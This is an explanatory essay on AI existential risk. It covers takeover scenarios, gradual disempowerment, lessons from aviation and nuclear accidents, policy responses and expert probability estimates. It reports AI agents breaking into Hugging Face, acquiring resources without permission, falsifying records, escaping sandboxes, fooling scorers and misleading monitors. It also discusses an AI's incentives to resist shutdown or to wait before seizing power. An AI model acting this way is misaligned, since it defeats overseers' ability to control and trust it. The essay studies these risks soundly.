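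An AI may not need to be fully self-sufficient to take over. Cotra suggests that it could direct people through cameras and earpieces, relying on them for physical labor but not expertise. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers. An AI that depended on those workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive.

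AI's dependence on people therefore protects against extinction much better than against loss of control. This protection lasts only as long as AI needs people, and companies are working hard to automate the jobs it needs them for. Cotra mentions that AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing small, self-copying machines based on biology. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

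### Intelligence and power

Intelligence alone might not give an AI control of the world, just as the most intelligent people seldom run it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from resources (such as money and computing power), the authority to make decisions, and coordination with people or other systems, all of which can add to an AI's influence. For example, a model that can design a factory still has to get someone to build it. But they do not think that every disaster would require all three, since a single action could set off a chain of failures in a fragile system.

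The usual reply is that intelligence helps to obtain all three. An AI could earn money, persuade people or break into computers. People may also hand over resources and authority because the AI does useful work. OpenAI's agents got their computing power this way, from a company that wanted to know what they could do with it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a system may have influence well beyond its formal authority, but they do not infer from this that its power would be unlimited.

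Supporters of the lethality argument often point out that humans came to dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength. But this took many thousands of years and depended on large numbers of people sharing what they had learned. The comparison suggests that intelligence can eventually lead to power, not that one clever system would gain it quickly. AI might gain power faster than humans did, since thousands of copies can work at once and share what they find, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

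An AI may also seek some power, such as by stopping its owner from turning it off, without trying to take over the world. The earlier result from Turner and colleagues shows that for most goals, an agent does better by staying on than by accepting shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this is not enough to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue their goals to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. It cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment" and finds that many of them fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

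### Would it be cheap to keep people alive?

The Earth receives about half a billionth of the sun's light. An AI that could build power stations across the solar system would therefore give up almost no energy by leaving the planet and its people alone. Critics of Soares's essay argue that an AI that cared even very slightly about humans might spare them, just as people spend some money protecting endangered species though most care far more about other things.

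Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do it. A man with $170 billion would barely notice losing $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. The comparison is a good argument against the claim that an indifferent AI would spare people because it could easily do so. It is a weaker argument against the claim that an AI might care a little, since rich people do give money to causes they care about.

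People might also be useful to an AI, as workers, trading partners or objects of study. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that a superintelligence could find something better than people for almost every purpose. In chess, a human working with a computer now plays worse than the computer alone. If an AI wanted a range of opinions, it could design many AI minds that would vary more than people do and use less energy. Soares adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. But horses survived, largely because some people like them.

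Much therefore depends on whether training leaves an AI with at least a little concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that far more of the possible outcomes leave it with none. But developers don't choose an AI's aims at random. They train it on human writing and reward it for being helpful, and a few of OpenAI's agents did refuse to join the attack. So an AI is more likely to have some concern for people than a randomly chosen mind would be. That concern might not survive many rounds of self-improvement, though, and people might not like the form it took.

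*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity would probably survive with a small share of the available resources. A superintelligence that had decided to keep people would have no reason to treat them badly. They might live very well on that share but never regain control of the future. Someone who accepts the first three claims of the chain could reasonably expect this outcome rather than extinction.

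### Two kinds of slow disaster

People could lose power to AI gradually, without a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risk from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, involves an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. With accumulative risk, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until it collapses permanently from a shock it could once have survived.

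The smaller harms are familiar ones, such as misinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and unfair automated decisions. Researchers usually study them separately from existential risk, and Kasirzadeh thinks this is a mistake. If people no longer trusted the news, millions had lost their jobs, and attacks on computer systems had become routine, a financial crisis or a faulty software update could do far more damage than it would today.

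Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse from which humanity cannot recover, and the impossibility of recovery is the hardest part to justify. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and European civilisation recovered. A general collapse would also shut down the data centres and power stations that AI needs, so AI might not be running to prevent people from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh compares the build-up of harms to climate change and nuclear weapons, but this shows only that dangers can accumulate, not that a society weakened by them could never recover.

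In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow route without a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. If AI did the work instead, much less money would reach ordinary people, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want.

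The same could happen to governments. They depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even dictators can't ignore them entirely. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. It could also use AI instead of soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. In culture, beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them have usually died out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs without human followers.

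These changes could reinforce one another. If people lose their jobs, the government might tax AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Prosperity would not prove that all was well, since in one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that this story leaves out how people would react. In his view, Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes things worse, and describes societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Earlier technologies provoked strikes, laws and political movements, and AI could do the same before it is powerful enough to make resistance useless. Even the expectation of superhuman AI might cause great upheaval. The public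 warnings of autumn 2026 lend his argument some support.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to overcome it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. People would also have less power to protest as governments came to need them less. Neither side has shown whether resistance or competition would be stronger. Resistance would probably have to come early, while companies and governments still depend on people.

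### Where the slow routes end

Kulveit and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". One co-author told Imagining the Digital Future that humanity could go extinct quickly or gradually. They reason that human flourishing takes a lot of resources, which people without influence could lose.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, AI systems make most of the decisions, but people may be richer than they are today and nobody has to die. In the second, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the world's measured wealth is high, because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

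Even absolute disempowerment falls far short of extinction. People need far fewer resources to survive than to flourish, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. People who grow their own food would not starve merely because prices rose. To kill everyone, the new economy would have to take or ruin every place where people can live. Kulveit and colleagues describe permanent disempowerment in the most detail, and their case for it is much stronger than their case for extinction.

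For a loss of control to end in extinction in this way, the economy would have to keep expanding after it stopped needing people. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who expects that industries able to sustain themselves without humans would eventually kill everyone through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe extinction as a side effect, but of a single AI's activity rather than a whole economy's. Both scenarios would require machines that can run the world's industry by themselves and people who can no longer limit its growth.

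## Could people learn from smaller accidents before a fatal one?

An escaped AI system could cause extinction only if people failed to stop it. They would have a better chance of stopping it if smaller accidents had already shown them what goes wrong, which is largely how flying became safe. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that commercial flights killed one passenger for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, but one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

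### How aviation and nuclear power learned

In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. British investigators then put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as repeated flights would, until the metal split. Tiny cracks had been growing from the corners of openings in the cabin. A public inquiry published the findings, so rival manufacturers could avoid the same mistake.

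Airlines also learned to study accidents that almost happened. In 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them and passes the lessons on to everyone.

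The nuclear industry also failed to learn from a smaller accident. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor of similar design in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged colleagues to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time. After the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies founded an institute to inspect plants and share what went wrong at each. The Soviet Union kept such lessons secret. Engineers in Lithuania found in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise a reactor's power, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know this in 1986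 when they pressed the shutdown button, which inserted the rods.

People can learn from an accident only if someone survives it and investigators have wreckage or records, along with enough independence to blame whoever is responsible. Other companies also have to hear the results, and the remedy has to arrive before the next accident. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, and the second came less than five months later.

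In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) draw a less comforting lesson from the same industries. Despite extensive testing, aircraft and reactors sometimes behaved in ways that operators could not correct in time. The paper therefore treats loss of control as a familiar engineering problem that gets harder as machines become more capable.

### AI as a normal technology

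Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect ordinary safety practice to work for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and stayed under human control. AI researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and customers need even longer to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

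Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's tests, but a later study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Buyers and regulators learn from failures like this to ask for better evidence.

This is also their answer to the story of a machine that destroys the world by following a careless order. An AI would have to prove reliable in less important jobs before anyone put it in charge of something important, and a system that took its orders too literally would fail in those earlier jobs. They recommend familiar precautions such as monitoring, audits, fail-safes, incident reports and as few permissions as possible for each system.

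Narayanan and Kapoor later made the limits of this view clearer. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and may kill everyone. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, and that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen that soon, which means much of their optimism depends on a forecast.

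### A failure nobody could study

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will no longer be able to learn from accidents once an AI system is powerful enough to defeat humanity. Engineers can test a safety method only on weaker systems, but one day they will rely on it to control one that powerful. If the method fails then, nobody will be left to investigate, so it has to work the first time.

They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on Earth for as long as they like, but they can't repair it after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and had to work out the probable cause without the wreckage.

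The untested step from weak systems to a stronger one is especially worrying because the stronger system would have different options. A weak system that would take over if it could has nothing to gain from trying, so it may behave exactly like a harmless one. People might then learn very little about a strong system from thousands of good results with weak ones.

But every new machine goes a little beyond what anyone has tested. A new airliner's first flight with passengers usually goes well because the aircraft resembles earlier ones and test pilots have already flown it. The size of the step matters. Suppose each generation of AI has one loss-of-control accident and people learn nothing from these accidents. If the chance that the accident is fatal starts at 1 percent and doubles with each generation until it reaches 100 percent, people will on average survive about five accidents before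 the fatal one. If the chance jumps from 1 percent to 100 percent in one generation, they will survive at most one.

People could learn a lot from five accidents if they had time to investigate each one. If a generation of AI systems lasts three months instead of three years, people get the same number of lessons but only a twelfth of the time to act on each.

A capable system might also avoid causing any small accidents. If it had a 1 percent chance of taking over now and expected a 50 percent chance in a year, it would do better to behave well and wait. But its developers might replace it before then, which would give it a reason to try early. A failed attempt would be a very useful warning, though people could not count on getting one.

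### Evidence from 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect dangers to appear as customers adopt AI, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing. Slow adoption offers little protection inside an AI company, which can use a new model as soon as it exists. But OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, so the break-in is weak evidence that ordinary precautions don't work.

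Failures grew in steps that people could survive, but the step from small cheats to the attack on Hugging Face was large.

The investigation was quick by the standards of other industries. A presidential commission took seven months to report on Three Mile Island, while Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But by then OpenAI was already running experiments on a newer model, Astra.

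The evidence on concealment is mixed. The agents in July wrote openly about their plans, but Mills's sources described unreleased models that misled their monitors. In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already collected evidence that models can change their behaviour when they detect a test. Aircraft inspectors don't have this problem, because an airliner doesn't fly differently when it is being inspected.

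### What followed the July warning shot

Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather they all slow down than all race, but each does better by racing whatever the others do.

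On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to its website, 1,171 people eventually signed, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories said they were concerned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, emphasises that they wanted the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those means, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure but does not mention it.

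The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found that OpenAI's own report on the break-in mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions. He was far more alarmed by the outside report, and wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events as too neat in fiction. The contrast is a good reason to let outsiders investigate, as they do in aviation.

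On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

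Amodei thought that slowing down could give researchers a year or two to study the faults of current models. He was not proposing to stop training new ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But those supervisors have legal powers that Anthropic's evaluators, who are there at the company's invitation, do not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

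By late November the evaluators had started work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gave figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic planned to have the evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them harder to manipulate.

OpenAI's behaviour changed too. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The repairs made after July had not ended the escapes, but the company was willing to stop work despite what it called "a real competitive cost".

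### How would anyone set a limit?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

They suggested measuring AI's progress by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next bit of text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. If more training raises the probability to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here falls from 2.30 to 2.08.

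On 4 December, a few days after Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. AI companies rarely reveal such data to their competitors. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it to set a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure.

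What happened in July makes the last problem serious. Reinforcement learning had rewarded OpenAI's agents for some of their break-ins, so a company could respect a limit on perplexity and still train agents like them. Pachocki did propose using other measurements alongside perplexity. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is more closely related to the danger.

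Constantin noticed that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what the penalty for breaking it would be. A promise like this does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each company still has to trust the others to keep it.

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He suggests the law should require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and control the overall pace of progress. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

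Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks this would leave far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China pressed on, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that.

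### What governments did

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump described as "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but mentions future laws only vaguely (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

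The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two countries learn from each other's accidents, but only if each government first finds out about accidents at its own companies.

Some binding rules existed, but lawmakers had written them before July. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and reduce, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026 under a timetable set two years earlier. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, which include loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. The Californian law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The break-in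 at Hugging Face injured nobody. Aviation became safer partly because pilots reported mistakes that had hurt no one, and if AI developers have to report a loss of control only after someone is hurt, regulators will miss many of the lessons.

Legislation also takes time. In June Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. By early December the evaluators at Anthropic, OpenAI's pauses and the published figures were real changes, but they all depended on the companies' goodwill.

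### Plans for an emergency

Stix and colleagues wrote their playbook for policymakers who cannot wait for researchers to understand what goes on inside a model. They focus on what people can control from outside: where an organisation uses an AI, which tools it can reach, and what it may do with them. Before connecting an agent to a tool, the owner should ask whether the task requires it, consider what else the tool would make possible, and restrict the tool accordingly. OpenAI's agents, for example, needed the package service to fetch software but did not need to leave files there for one another.

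Stix and colleagues expect these precautions to become harder to keep up as companies and governments give AI more access to important systems. Society would then probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could be enough for an AI to cause a loss of control. They therefore think some danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment. They want governments to prepare emergency plans that are easy to carry out, and developers to test and monitor their systems continuously.

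An emergency plan is useful only if someone notices the emergency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. Analysts list possible signs in advance and then look for them. The seven signs for AI are scheming, manipulation, deception, attempts to avoid shutdown, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. What analysts find determines the warning level:

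| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several signs in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is large |

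In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the main difference between levels 3 and 4 is that at level 4, people may be losing the ability to reverse what is happening.

The Hugging Face incident does not fit this scale well. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, and people could still stop the agents, which suggests level 3. But the agents also acquired resources without permission, falsified some of their records and harmed a real company, all of which suggests level 4. The scale is based on the idea that people will see danger in laboratories before it reaches the outside world, but in July the test itself led directly to harm outside.

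Responders would also have to decide what kind of emergency they face. Gruetzemacher distinguishes systems that deliberately undermine human control from those that become uncontrollable because of how they interact. For the second kind, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the pause that ended the Flash Crash or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. These work because breaking the connection stops the trouble. An AI that resists would adapt, so for the first kind he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. Political leaders would have to authorise the drastic ones.

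OpenAI's agents had features of both kinds. They were trying to fool a scorer and showed little interest in fighting their human supervisors, but they rebuilt their message board within a day of the restart. A single automatic cut-off in early July would have given the responders some time, but they would still have needed to understand what they had interrupted.

Most plans of this sort are less than two years old, and no government has had to use one against an AI that resisted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that their institute ran two exercises in which participants worked through an imaginary loss of control. The exercises revealed a wide gap in how well people understood the possible consequences.

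## How likely do experts think it is, and what are the numbers worth?

Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from well under 1 percent to 99.99 percent, partly because the people making them have different events and time periods in mind.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries. It was run by MIT FutureTech, a research group in the United States, and the University of Queensland in Australia. Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. Many worked at universities, and only nine came from leading AI companies.

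The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that companies and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

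These are the average chances of catastrophic harm for five of the risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if no new safeguards were adopted. But harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The botnet that Amodei warned about in September would qualify by its cost even if nobody died. Environmental harm from AI got 12 percent even with safeguards, though hardly anyone expects it to wipe out humanity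 by 2030. Extinction would also count as catastrophic, but the estimates don't show how much of each probability was for extinction.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless summarised the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Forecasters in those tournaments put the probability of reaching it by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

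Combining the risks into one figure is also a mistake. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because they did not ask the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

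An older survey did ask about extinction, or nearly. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the results. Each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

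| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| The chance that it happens because people cannot control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. But different people answered the two questions, so no one was necessarily inconsistent. Most people also answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. When 47 percent of a group say 10 percent or more, the median is 5 percent, and when 51 percent do, it is 10 percent.

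The average answer to the first question was 16.2 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Journalists who want a bigger figure can quote the average and still be accurate.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says journalists mostly reported the median estimate as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That description leaves out disempowerment, which the estimate also covers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is for literal extinction, and says some evidence suggests the share is low.

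Most respondents (68 percent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 55 percent of those asked thought public concern about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. On a separate question, the average chance they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, while the fear was becoming mainstream.

Support among AI researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the size of any change is uncertain.

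### Forecasters against AI experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament on threats to humanity. It invited specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. According to Grace and colleagues, the 88 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk in general. Few AI experts took part, so their median is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

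One explanation for the gap is that the experts overrate the danger, since people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying it. The other is that the superforecasters didn't understand AI well enough. They earned their reputation by forecasting questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasting extinction by 2100.

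The tournament also asked whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent, and an AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups were far too sceptical about how fast AI would improve, and this counts against the superforecasters in particular. But they could still be right that people would survive advanced AI.

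### Named estimates

Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20 percent in August 2026, though he calls every such figure a wild guess and told CNN that people who name these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". Scribner lists other estimates, including around 20 percent from Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Amodei for a catastrophic outcome, and 99.99 percent from Yampolskiy.

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. His estimate is unusual because he specified both the outcome and the time frame. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his post correctly but a few lines later misstates the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

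Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, gave no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement is vaguer than a percentage but gives more detail about what he expects and when.

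### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of these people have not published any working. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did, in a report from 2022 called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He broke the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan and act strategically (65 percent).
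2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. Their power grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 percent).
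6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. This estimate covers only one route to permanent human disempowerment, whether or not anyone dies.

The total is sensitive to the steps that people know least about. If the third and fifth steps are each 70 percent instead of 40, the total rises to about 16 percent, and if both are 20 percent, it falls to 1.3 percent. Few people could explain why 40 percent is a better estimate for either step than 20 or 70.

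The first two steps look much more likely after 2026 than they did in 2022. But if both were certain, the total would rise only to 9.9 percent.

Carlsmith finished the first version of his calculation, the best-known careful one in the field, in 2021. By May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, at least double the original figure.

### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

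Multiplying enough probabilities together makes almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, for an overall chance of 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

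People tend to avoid extreme numbers. Someone who believes a catastrophe is 50 percent likely, and that it requires six equally likely steps, would have to give each step 89 percent. Many people would write 70 percent for a step they consider likely, and six such steps multiply to 12 percent.

People who multiply the chances of successive steps also forget to update as they go. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fourth should be higher. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and that each of two safeguards has a 10 percent chance of failing if it is easy and a 90 percent chance if it is hard. Each safeguard fails half the time on average, so a careless analyst multiplies 50 percent by 50 percent and concludes that both will fail 25 percent of the time. But the chance that both fail is 1 percent if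 AI is easy to control and 81 percent if it is hard, so the right answer is the average of the two, 41 percent.

The usual reply is that these are errors in choosing the numbers. Multiplying them is exact as long as each number really assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith defined his probabilities that way, although it is easier to write down a conditional probability than to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened.

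Splitting the question into steps can also push the estimate up. A person who lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90 percent chance, ends up with a 47 percent chance of disaster. People who estimate the total directly can make a different error, because a specific story often seems more likely than the general claim that includes it. That may be why AI researchers gave a higher median estimate when the question mentioned losing control. A sensible check is to estimate the risk both directly and in steps, then find out why the two answers differ.

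Another complaint is that a chain of steps leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips one. Sienicki and Sienicki cite Carlsmith's argument but decline to estimate the probability of extinction, and they think a single multiplication for all AI risk would hide the differences between, say, misuse and a misaligned system. If Carlsmith's numbers are right, his total is therefore only a minimum for existential risk from AI in general.

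### Why the past cannot supply the number

Doctors can tell a patient that an operation has a 2 percent death rate because thousands of people have had it. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about risks with no such record, including misalignment, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime.

Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the size of the danger. Anyone alive to check the record would find that their own species had survived, whether the risk had been small or large.

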